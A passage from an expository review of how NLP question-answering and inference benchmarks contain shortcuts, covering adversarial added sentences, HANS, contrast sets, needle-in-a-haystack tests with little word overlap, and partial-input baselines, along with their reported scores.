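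This is far from the 6% that Yang and colleagues had estimated. Distractors explain some of the difference, since they looked for questions that could be answered from one of the two relevant paragraphs and didn't consider whether the other eight paragraphs, the distractors, made a question easy. But 34 of the 100 questions are redundant or one-step, and those have shortcuts whatever the distractors are, so the two teams must also have disagreed about what answering a question requires.

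Two months earlier, Jifan Chen and Durrett (2019) had reached a similar result with a different test. (Jifan Chen was not involved in the Stanford analysis.) In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, they trained a network to pick the sentence that contains the answer while scoring each sentence separately. The network picked a correct sentence for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice, and for 88.0% of SQuAD questions. Finding the sentence is easier than giving the answer, so these figures somewhat overstate how often such a system could answer correctly.

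One of their examples needs no guess about types. The question is which city has the head office of the hotel company that the Oberoi family is part of. The reader is supposed to work out first that the company is the Oberoi Group. But the sentence with the answer describes the Oberoi Group as "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", which shares so many words with the question that word matching alone finds it.

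Some HotpotQA questions did require two documents. Min and colleagues classed 45% of the comparison questions as certain to need both paragraphs. One example is "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" The one-paragraph system did little better than chance on these questions. But the overall score also included questions that had shortcuts, and a system could get close to the top of the results list by doing well on those.

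### Attempts at repair

To test whether stronger distractors would solve the problem, Min and colleagues retrieved 50 candidate paragraphs for each question and used the eight that their one-paragraph system scored as most likely to contain the answer. With these distractors, the system's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. It fell to 40.7 when they restricted the candidates to paragraphs about the same type of thing as the relevant ones.

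They then trained the system on distractors chosen in the same way, and it regained most of the lost score, reaching 60.1 on the first set and 58.4 on the second. The new distractors had fooled one particular trained system, and the retrained system found other cues within a single paragraph. A drop in one system's score is therefore poor evidence that the shortcuts are gone.

Making the system search all of Wikipedia looked more promising, because Wikipedia has many animals with former names. The one-paragraph system scored only 38.4 there, but much of that loss came from the search. The bonobo question doesn't contain the word "bonobo", so a search for the question's words doesn't find the bonobo paragraph. When the team gave the system 500 retrieved paragraphs and made sure that the two relevant ones were among them, it scored 53.1, which showed that reading one paragraph at a time was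 often enough even with hundreds of distractors.

Other researchers built a new dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, and tested it with a one-paragraph BERT system before release. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) reports an F1 of 55.9, which is 8.7 points lower than on HotpotQA, and concludes that many of the questions need several steps. The drop is encouraging but weak evidence for that conclusion. A multi-hop network also scored lower on answers than it did on HotpotQA, so some of the 8.7 points may reflect general difficulty. An F1 of 55.9 is also high for a system that is supposed to be unable to do the task.

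Chen and Durrett had recommended running such a check on any new multi-hop dataset. They also advised against multiple choice unless the designers first made sure that a system couldn't pick the answer without the passage. This was roughly the same lesson as that of the CNN data three years earlier, that designers should build the strongest shortcut they can think of before anyone else does.

### What later evaluations kept

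Some of these datasets remained in use with large language models, though not always in the form their designers intended. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models across many tasks, includes NarrativeQA but gives the models the plot summaries instead of the books and scripts. The test then takes much less computation, but it loses its main protection against shallow matching, because the question writers had worked from those same summaries. In the original experiments, a network that picks spans scored 36.3 with the summaries and 6.2 with passages from the full stories, and Kočiský and colleagues attributed the lower score to the lack of shared wording.

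HotpotQA was still in use in August 2026. *KGCaRe* (2026) uses 500 of HotpotQA's 7,405 development questions to test a question-answering method that combines language models with automatically built networks of facts. It describes all the development questions as hard multi-hop questions. They count as hard because a network from 2018 could not answer them confidently, but the 2019 studies had found one-step shortcuts in many of them. A method could therefore score high on such a sample by combining documents or by using a shortcut, such as picking the only animal mentioned in ten paragraphs.

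## Changing the passage so that word matching fails

When a shortcut can answer a question, a right answer doesn't show whether the system used it. One remedy is to change the text so that the shortcut leads to a wrong answer. In the Clarkson question, "producer X will not press charges", the answer was the only marker in the extract that directly followed "producer". Suppose someone added "producer ent88 will not press charges against ent41, his agent says" to the end of the article. The right answer would still be ent193, because the new sentence is about a different dispute. But a program that compares the words around the blank with the words around each name would now choose ent88, because the words around it match exactly. A system that switches to ent88 was probably matching words.

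Since 2017, researchers have run several such altered-input tests, mostly on the datasets that came after CNN/Daily Mail.

### The wrong quarterback

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tried this on SQuAD, a set of crowdsourced questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Their main example is a paragraph about the oldest quarterbacks to play in a Super Bowl. In it, Peyton Manning holds the record at 39, and the previous holder is John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. An ensemble of BiDAF, the network that had done well on CNN with 19-word windows, correctly answered John Elway.

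Jia and Liang's procedure, AddSent, first alters the question so that a sentence answering the new version can't also answer the old one. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with others that occur in similar contexts. Here it changed 38 to 37, XXXIII to XXXIV, and the Super Bowl to the "Champ Bowl".

Next, the program picks a fake answer of the same type as the right one from a fixed list, which has one answer for each of 26 types. If the right answer is a person, the fake one is always Jeff Dean.

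A set of about 50 grammatical rules then turns the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. In this case it would be something like "The quarterback who was 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV is Jeff Dean". (Jia and Liang print only the finished sentence, so this intermediate version is a guess.)

Finally, five crowdworkers each correct the statement, and three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer. AddSent tries each surviving version on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. The finished sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." BiDAF answered "Jeff Dean" when this sentence was added to the end of the paragraph.

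The scores below are F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), usually multiplied by 100, where P is the share of the system's words that are in the right answer and R is the share of the right answer's words that the system gave. "Jeff Dean" gets 0 because it shares no words with the right answer.

Jia and Liang used AddSent to test 16 published systems on 1,000 SQuAD questions. They also tried a milder version, which adds one of the approved sentences at random without querying the system, and gave both versions to crowdworkers.

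| Average F1 | Original paragraph | One random sentence added | Worst of up to five sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

No system held up well. The best score under AddSent was 46.6, and the BiDAF ensemble fell from 80.0 to 34.2.

Most of the people's 13-point drop probably comes from taking the worst of several attempts. Someone who slips at random on 3% of questions will slip at least once in five tries about 14% of the time. In the middle column, which is the fairer comparison, people lost 3 points and the systems lost 29. People and systems also made different mistakes. When an added sentence turned a right answer wrong, the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely had taken the new answer from that sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

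### Too sensitive or too stable

Researchers had already fooled image classifiers by adding noise too faint for people to see. The classifier changes its answer even though the picture still shows the same thing. Jia and Liang call this oversensitivity.

AddSent exposes the opposite fault, overstability, in which a system fails to react to a change that matters. In one of the paper's examples, "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" share most of their words, but the second sentence doesn't help answer a question about Tesla. An overstable system treats the two sentences as equivalent.

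A system can have one fault without the other. For example, a program that only counts shared words would rarely change its answer because of an extra space or a different font, but the sentence about Jeff Dean would easily fool it.

### Was it just strange text?

Perhaps the systems failed because they had never seen sentences like AddSent's in training, and would do fine on normal text. One AddSent paragraph ends with a remark about the Champ Bowl, and Wikipedia paragraphs do not normally end that way. Another item states that the "NBC division of Central Park" handles foreign television distribution.

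The pattern of errors mostly points to word matching. The systems took their wrong answers from the added sentence, and they kept the right answer more often when the original paragraph repeated the question's wording. For the BiDAF ensemble, the question shared a run of four words with the original paragraph in 41.5% of the cases where the system kept the right answer, compared with 21.0% of the cases where it did not. A word matcher would behave the same way, since a close match in the original sentence can outweigh the match in the added one.

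But strange text also lowered scores by itself. In another experiment, Jia and Liang searched for sequences of ten common English words that would make a system answer wrongly, without deliberately using any words from the question. Adding this gibberish cut the average score of four systems from 75.7 to 46.1, which word matching doesn't explain well. So the drop under AddSent is good evidence of overstability, but its exact size doesn't measure how much the systems relied on shared words.

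Training on altered paragraphs raised BiDAF's score under AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the list of fake answers, so that the false person became Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean, the retrained network scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the original fake answers. The HotpotQA researchers saw a similar result two years later, when a system retrained on harder distractors learned to rely on new cues.

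### The same words with a different meaning

A better-controlled design came from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A system could get this right by understanding the grammar, or by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This shortcut gives the wrong answer if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but means the reverse.

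McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used templates to generate 30,000 pairs of this kind, a set they called HANS. The first sentence always contains all the words of the second, but the second follows from it in only half the pairs. A system that understands the sentences should do well on both halves, while one that uses the shortcut should get nearly every pair right when the second sentence follows and nearly every pair wrong when it doesn't.

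They tested four systems trained on MNLI, a large crowdsourced collection of sentence pairs. MNLI's training data encourages the shortcut. Of the pairs with complete word overlap that McCoy and colleagues counted, 2,158 supported it and 261 contradicted it, so it was right 89% of the time. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS it did as follows, averaged over the five sentence types in each group:

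| Shortcut | A pair that defeats it | BERT correct when the second sentence follows | BERT correct when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words in any order | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken run of words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| A complete clause | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 100% | 16% |

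The other three systems did even worse in the last column on average, mostly scoring below 10%. Guessing would give 50%.

This result is much harder to blame on unfamiliar text. A system that was merely confused by odd sentences about doctors and actors should lose accuracy in both columns. BERT was close to perfect in one and far below chance in the other. (A habit of answering "follows" whenever in doubt would produce the same pattern, so HANS can't quite prove that the overlap was the cause.)

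Crowdworkers also found the pairs difficult. They got only 76% right, even after McCoy and colleagues had discarded more than half of the workers for failing simple control questions. But their accuracy was similar whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or didn't (77%). Three people with training in linguistics averaged 97%.

BERT did very well on HANS after the team added 30,000 similar pairs to its training data, an increase of about 8%, and its MNLI score hardly changed. To test whether it had only memorised the templates, the team left some sentence types out of the extra training. BERT then got every pair right in which the subject and object swap places, a type on which it had scored 0% before. But it scored 0% on passives where the second sentence does follow from the first, probably because the extra data only included passives where it doesn't.

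McCoy and colleagues concluded that the problem came more from the training data than from the networks. The ordinary MNLI test could not have revealed this problem, because its pairs came from the same source as the training pairs and the same shortcut worked on them.

### Small edits by people who know the dataset

HANS sentences are simple and rather artificial. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) started from real test questions instead. Researchers who knew the ten existing datasets well, mostly their creators, made small changes that usually changed the right answer. In one sentence, Colonel Collins followed a normal progression "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of events but leaves nearly every word in place.

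Many of the edits targeted known shortcuts. DROP is a set of questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic. Its questions about which of two events came first tend to mention the events in the same order as the paragraph, so the editors swapped the order of the events in the question or the paragraph, or swapped their dates.

Gardner and colleagues also avoided one weakness of AddSent, which searches for whatever fools a particular system. They edited without using any system, to avoid tailoring the questions to one system's failings. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes.

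The table shows results for five of the ten datasets. Scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref and percentage correct for the others. The last column gives the share of questions for which the system got the original and all its edited versions right.

| Dataset | System, original | System, edited | People, original | People, edited | System right on every version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (counting and arithmetic) | 79.9 | 54.2 | – | – | 39.0 |
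| Quoref (coreference) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 | 29.9 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | – | – | 59.0 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 77.8 |
| Perspectrum (arguments for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 | 78.8 |

On the film reviews, people did equally well on both versions, so the edits hadn't made the reviews unnatural or unclear. On Quoref they lost almost seven points, and some of the system's 15-point loss there may be due to harder questions. (The people were members of the research team who hadn't written the edits they answered, so ordinary readers might have found them more difficult.)

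The IMDb figures suggest that the mistakes of the system, a version of BERT, were again mostly due to overstability. It was wrong on 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edited reviews, and it got at least one version wrong in 22.2% of pairs. The two error rates add up to 22.0%, almost the same figure, so it can hardly ever have got both versions wrong, assuming that the 6.2% error rate also holds for the particular reviews the team edited. Since the edits turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one or the reverse, getting exactly one version wrong means giving both the same verdict.

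Gardner and colleagues point out that any test of this type can show that a system hasn't learned the task properly, but not that it has, because nobody can write every possible edit.

### Whether robustness comes with competence

Language models have become far better at these tasks since BERT. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that as models master a task they also become robust on it, so researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately. They gave nine models questions from six datasets, including IMDb and BoolQ, with 24 versions of each question. The versions differed in wording, the examples before the question, the model's randomness setting, or meaningless noise such as tabs in place of spaces. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave equivalent answers to all 24.

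Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On IMDb the models were right 95 to 97% of the time and fully consistent on 81 to 94% of the reviews. If errors fell at random, a model with 96% accuracy would be fully consistent on only about 38% of the reviews (0.96²⁴).

Beating that figure is less impressive than it sounds, because errors cluster on the harder reviews, and a model that always misjudged the same 4% would be perfectly consistent. The link between accuracy and robustness is also partly true by definition, since a model that is always right must always give the same answer. There were exceptions to this link, such as on BoolQ, where two sizes of the same open model were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

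More importantly, all 24 versions mean the same thing, so the study measures oversensitivity, whereas AddSent, HANS and contrast sets test for overstability. Tabs would not change the answers of a system using the HANS shortcut, and it would still wrongly conclude that the doctor paid the actor. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not extend to adversarial changes or changes of meaning.

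The contrast sets still give their idea some support. The systems with the two highest original scores, on IMDb and Perspectrum, also had the two smallest losses. But the DROP system originally scored 79.9 and lost more than any other, so a high original score did not always mean a small loss.

### Finding a sentence without its words

Current language models can take in whole books, and developers often check this with a needle-in-a-haystack test. They hide one sentence, the needle, in a long, irrelevant text and ask about it. In the standard version, the question repeats most of the needle's words, so a model can find the sentence by matching words.

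*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes most of the word overlap between the question and the needle. One needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The answer is Yuki, because the opera house is in Dresden. The question and the needle share no important words. A harder version asks who has been to the state of Saxony, which also requires knowing that Dresden is in Saxony. By the team's measure, about 90% of the question's words appear in the needle in the standard test, compared with 7% in NoLiMa.

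The haystacks consist of short snippets from ten books, joined at random. The team removed passages that suggested another answer or contained words too close to those in the question. They tested 58 pairs of needles and questions at 26 positions in each of five haystacks, for a total of 7,540 trials at each length.

All 13 models in the main experiment accepted at least 128,000 tokens. By 32,000 tokens, 11 of them had fallen to half their short-text score or less. These five, in per cent correct, give an idea of the range among models of 2024:

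| Model | Short text (up to 1,000 tokens) | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 89.2 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 63.9 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 72.1 | 42.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5 | 61.7 | 29.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.9 | 39.5 | 7.4 |

The short-text score is slightly inflated because it takes each question's best result from three lengths. GPT-4.1, which the team added in 2025, scored 79.8% at 32,000 tokens and 64.7% at 128,000.

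When accuracy falls as the input gets longer, missing words may not be the cause. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put everything a model needed at the start of the input, the question at the end, and irrelevant text in between. With inputs of about 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 out of 1,000 exam problems exactly, yet its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%. Some models did worse even when blank space replaced the irrelevant text.

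NoLiMa has controls that partly answer this. When the question named the opera house directly, Llama 3.3 70B was right 98.5% of the time at 32,000 tokens. It scored 56.2% on one-step questions like the Dresden one and 25.9% on two-step questions. Length alone clearly didn't stop it from finding a sentence that shared words with the question. But the direct question also removes the need to know where the opera house is, so this comparison changes two things at once. Another version kept the original questions but listed four characters' names to choose from, one of which was in the needle. Accuracy rose to 93.1% on the one-step questions and 87.2% on the two-step ones. The model could evidently make the connection in a long text once it had a word to search for, although having only four candidates must also have helped.

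The team also reused the idea behind AddSent by adding a distracting sentence, such as "There was an article about Dresden in the daily newspaper", which shares the question's key word but doesn't mention any character. This reduced the length up to which GPT-4o stayed above 85% of its short-text score from 8,000 tokens to 1,000.

### Models tested in 2026

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues published results for newer models in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* in October 2026. They used a reduced form of NoLiMa that kept only the needles about diet, with texts of up to a million characters (roughly 240,000 tokens). In a typical needle, Stuart has been vegan for years. The one-step question is who cannot eat fish-based meals, and the two-step question is who cannot eat brandade, a dish made with salt cod.

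Each model had 16 trials per question type at each length. The table shows how many it got right when it had to return only the answer.

| Model | One step, 100,000 characters | One step, 1 million | Two steps, 100,000 characters | Two steps, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | too long | 14 | too long |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 9 | 6 |
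| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 13 | 13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

GPT-5 missed one of 32 questions with a text of a million characters, on a task where matching words barely helps. Gemini 3 Flash answered every one-step question correctly. It missed some two-step questions, but slightly more at 10,000 characters than at a million, so length was not the problem. The accuracy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, still declined steeply as the text got longer.

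The newer models have improved, but these scores don't show that they would pass the full NoLiMa. With 16 trials, even a perfect result is compatible with a true success rate of about 80%. The reduced test also seems easier than the original. GPT-4o got 29 out of 32 right with 200,000 characters, or about 48,000 tokens, whereas its score on the full version had already fallen to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Banerjee and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in other experiments but did not run this test on them, so the table doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

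## Withholding part of the input

Removing part of the text is a simpler check than changing it. If a system can still answer the Clarkson question without the article, or pick the right name without the question, the item doesn't test whether the system can connect the two. Researchers call this a partial-input test. It needs no new sentences or crowdworkers, so anyone who has the dataset can run it.

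### Judging a sentence without its premise

The method became well known in 2018 through natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from a first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Two teams, led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak, hid the premise and gave their classifiers only the hypothesis. On SNLI, a crowdsourced collection of 570,000 pairs, the classifiers should then have been right about a third of the time. Gururangan's classifier got 67.0%, and Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, later got 70.1% with BERT, which scored 88.3% when it had both sentences. Poliak's classifier scored 35 points higher than always choosing the most common label would, according to Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context,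 but they don't*.

The clues came from how people wrote the data. SNLI's premises are photo captions, and crowdworkers wrote a hypothesis to fit each verdict. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) lists "no", "sleeping" and "cat" among the giveaway words that Poliak's team often found in contradictions. "Sleeping" was presumably common because an easy way to contradict a caption about busy people is to write that they are asleep.

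### Removing the question or the passage

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran the same kind of test on five reading datasets, including CNN. They complained that papers introducing such datasets often didn't report how well a system could do if it ignored the question or the passage.

They made the question useless by pairing each passage with a randomly chosen question while keeping the original answer. They made the passage useless by replacing it with random words and scattering the candidate answers among them, so that the system still had answers to choose from. They used the Gated-Attention Reader for the fill-in-the-blank datasets below and QANet, a newer network, for SQuAD. The table gives F1 for SQuAD and percentage correct for the other datasets. The guessing rates are approximate.

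| Dataset | Random guess | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 4 | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 32 | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 10 | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 10 | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| SQuAD | near 0 | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

On CNN, the network scored almost half as much with the passage alone as with both passage and question. This is not very surprising, because picking the most frequent entity had already scored 33.2% in 2015 without using the question. The 25.6% for the question alone is harder to explain, because a question with anonymised names gives no clue to which marker is the answer. The network could have counted markers if the random passages repeated each one as often as the article had, but Kaushik and Lipton don't say whether the passages did.

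Who-did-What keeps people's real names, and the researchers suspected the network had memorised facts about particular people. They took this as support for anonymising the CNN data.

The Children's Book Test, Facebook's collection of 20-sentence extracts with a word missing from the 21st sentence, did worse. A memory network, which is a weaker system, scored 55.7% on missing verbs and 56.9% on missing prepositions when given only the question, slightly more than it scored when also given the story. This makes sense, because the rest of a sentence often determines which preposition fits.

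Kaushik and Lipton also tested the memory network with only the last of the 20 sentences. Its accuracy hardly changed for names (22.8%, against 22.6% with all 20) and rose for prepositions (37.9%, against 34.1%), but fell by almost seven points for common nouns. They concluded that the long passages made the test look harder than it was. But the version of the network they used here was poor at the task. The Gated-Attention Reader got 74.9% on names with the full story, so a better system may well have been using the earlier sentences.

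The fifth dataset, bAbI, consists of 20 artificial tasks, which a program generates from templates with a vocabulary of about 150 words. Without the question, the memory network still scored at least 50% on 14 of them, though 50% is only chance on tasks with yes-or-no answers. On two tasks it scored the same with or without the question (94% and 100%), and the 100% score means that the passage alone is enough to determine the answer. On another task it did better without the question (60%) than with it (39%). On a further task, the question alone gave 91%, compared with 93% for the question and passage together.

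### Why CNN did well

Kaushik and Lipton knew about the Stanford analysis and still wrote that CNN appeared to be the "most carefully designed" of the fill-in-the-blank datasets they had tested. The raw scores aren't quite comparable, because guessing is right much more often on Who-did-What. One way to adjust for this is to divide the partial-input score's lead over guessing by the full-input score's lead. CNN still comes out best, with the better of its two partial-input scores keeping only 46% of the lead, compared with 58% for Who-did-What, 63% for names in the children's books and 72% for common nouns.

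This result is compatible with the Stanford team's finding that most answerable CNN questions need only one matching or paraphrased sentence, because word matching needs both texts. In the Clarkson item, the rule is to find the marker that follows "producer", the word before the blank. A program needs the question to identify "producer" as the word to look for, and the article to find which marker follows it. The rule therefore fails both partial-input tests but answers the full item correctly, with no understanding of the story.

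Feng and colleagues built an extreme version of this problem. They added a code letter to each premise and another to each hypothesis, chosen so that the pair of letters gives the verdict:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | follows | neither | contradicts |
| Premise has C | contradicts | follows | neither |
| Premise has E | neither | contradicts | follows |

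Each letter appears with all three verdicts, so one letter alone doesn't reveal the answer. A system given both sentences can look up the answer from the two letters and score 100% without reading anything else. If a dataset contained only the code letters, a system given only one half could do no better than guess, so the dataset would pass both partial-input tests.

Feng and colleagues also found a milder case in the real SNLI data. When they gave BERT only the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved about 15% of the pairs it had previously got wrong. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the extra noun was "camera", and BERT correctly changed its answer to "contradicts". In similar training pairs, a child in the caption was smiling at a camera. Feng and colleagues call such a pattern useless to people. That may be too strong,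 since people in photographs do tend to smile, but BERT still answered without seeing the rest of the premise.

A low partial-input score therefore rules out only shortcuts that use just the part of the input the system received. This is also true for SQuAD, which Kaushik and Lipton called unusually carefully designed. A shortcut like looking for a date near the question's words needs both the question and the paragraph, so withholding either one can't rule it out. That kind of shortcut covered most of a sample of SQuAD questions that one network had answered correctly.

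### Shorter questions and shuffled words

Removing less of the input can reveal some of the shortcuts that need both the passage and the question. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, kept the passage but cut the question down to its first few words. One SQuAD question asks when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system. The passage has only one date, November 2014, so a system given only the word "When" can still answer.

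On SQuAD as a whole, the network BiDAF scored an F1 of 77.2 with full questions, 44.6 with the first four words, 25.0 with the first two and 14.9 with only the first, so most SQuAD questions evidently needed more than their first word. On RACE, the set of English exam questions, the Gated-Attention Reader fell only from 42.7% to 36.4% when it saw one word of the question. On MCTest, it did no better with the whole question (34.3%) than with one word (34.9%). Guessing gives 25% on both tests, so these are poor scores. They show that the network made little use of the question, but they don't show that the question was unnecessary.

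The team then selected hard questions, whose answers could not be found using either the first two words of the question or the sentence most similar to it. BiDAF's F1 on the hard SQuAD questions was 45.2. Part of that drop comes from the selection, because the team had removed questions that BiDAF could answer from two words. The selection effect is clear on MCTest, where accuracy on the hard questions was 4.3%, far below random guessing.

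A second study tried 12 kinds of removal on ten datasets. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, reasoned that if a system still answers correctly after losing the information that a skill depends on, the question didn't require that skill. Shuffling the words of a sentence, for instance, makes "The actor was paid by the judge" indistinguishable from "The judge was paid by the actor". These are the results of a large version of BERT on four of the datasets, in F1 for SQuAD and HotpotQA and percentage correct for the others:

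| Change to the text | SQuAD | HotpotQA | RACE | MCTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 63.6 | 68.8 | 87.8 |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3 | 53.7 | 66.8 | 82.5 |
| No function words ("the", "of", "not") | 80.7 | 56.2 | 62.0 | 80.3 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 43.1 | 59.7 | 70.6 |
| Words shuffled across the whole passage | 35.9 | 23.6 | 51.7 | 47.2 |
| Every word replaced by a numbered label | 61.2 | 16.8 | 26.1 | 25.3 |

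In the first four altered versions, BERT had trained on normal text, so some of the loss may just be confusion at seeing scrambled sentences. When the team also trained it on text with shuffled sentences, its SQuAD score rose from 62.1 to 82.4. So for most SQuAD questions that BERT could answer, it didn't need to know who did what to whom. (The shuffling was not quite complete. To keep the answer in one piece, the team cut each SQuAD and HotpotQA sentence into segments as long as the answer and shuffled those, so a three-word answer left the text in chunks of three words.)

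The test in the last row extends the CNN designers' anonymisation from names to the entire vocabulary. It replaces each word with a part of speech and a number, such as @noun7, and BERT trains on the result. One question is to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared in 1858. "Virgin Mary" becomes "@noun7 @noun8", "appear" becomes "@verb4" and "to" becomes "@prep4". The passage contains "@noun7 @noun8 @adv3 @verb4 @prep4 @noun27 @noun28 @noun29", and BERT answered with the last three labels, which stand for Saint Bernadette Soubirous. BERT had no real words to understand, so it must have matched a pattern. Over all the SQuAD questions, it scored an F1 of 61.2, two thirds of the 91.5 it scored on normal text.

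Accuracy on RACE and MCTest fell to the level of guessing in this condition, perhaps because their answer options often use different words from the passage. But BERT still scored 51.7% on RACE when the whole passage was jumbled. The team gave people 20 of the RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly from the normal text. With the passages jumbled, people could find a good reason for an answer in 30% of them, while BERT got 75% right. BERT was probably using regularities in the answer options that people don't notice, though 20 questions is a small sample.

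If a system answers a question correctly without word order, then at least one system can do without it, unless the question was multiple choice and the system guessed correctly. A wrong answer doesn't show that the question requires word order, since a different system might find another way to answer it. The test is also uninformative for questions that the system couldn't answer even with the full input.

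### Whether a system uses the shortcut

A high partial-input score shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a system with the full input uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to teaching a person from examples that allow cheating. Given the full input, the person may still learn to do the task properly.

To find out, they selected SNLI pairs whose verdict a simple model could get right, usually from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise so that the verdict changed. For example, one hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise she walks the ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise the ox carries her through the Sahara, but a system that ignored the premise would still answer "contradicts". RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs right, so it was clearly using the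 premise.

The paper describes RoBERTa's accuracy as consistently above 70%, but RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time when the edit changed the correct label from "neither" to "follows". The title's "but they don't" is therefore too sweeping. The paper concludes more mildly that a high partial-input score is a warning that a system might be ignoring part of the input.

Elazar and colleagues automated the check by replacing the premise or passage with one from an unrelated item. "The dog barked" is no evidence about whether some men were shuffled around, so a system that had answered "follows" should now answer "neither". Across ten datasets, they found that how much a system relied on one part of the input depended mainly on the data. When they gave the language model GPT-3 more worked examples, it became less sensitive to the swap, even though its accuracy on the ordinary test improved.

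The same distinction now matters for AI systems that judge other AI systems. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests models that read the record of an AI agent's failed attempt and look for the mistake. It moves one misleading cue in the record but leaves the mistake where it was, so any change in a model's answer must come from moving the cue.

### Language models without the document

Large language models have already learned a great deal about the world, so they may answer a question about a real document from memory. The CNN designers had used anonymisation to avoid this problem. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of long documents, checks for it by removing the document. Average accuracy on questions about single documents was 73% with the document and 31% without it. The questions that models still answered correctly without the document were about well-known facts, such as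 the 2030 date of a malaria target.

Older datasets vary widely in how many of their questions a model can answer without the passage. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports results without passages for OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. It answered 5.8% of SQuAD questions and 7.9% of HotpotQA questions correctly, but 61.4% of the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, where a coin toss would get about half. A larger model would presumably know more of the answers, so these figures don't show how well other models would do without the passages.

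Researchers can also vary how much context a model gets. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a text a language model needs to predict the next token. They started with the last 32 tokens and added more until the model gave the right token with a clear lead over its second choice. In texts of up to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough for 75 to 80% of predictions. Their material included CNN and Daily Mail articles.

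A model's average success at prediction gives little information about its use of distant text, because so few of the predictions depend on it. But the result doesn't show that three quarters of reading is local. The team counted only predictions that the model got right, with confidence, from the full text, which probably favours easy ones. Many words in ordinary text are also easy to predict, such as the second half of a name or the "of" in "because of".

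### Answering from the options alone

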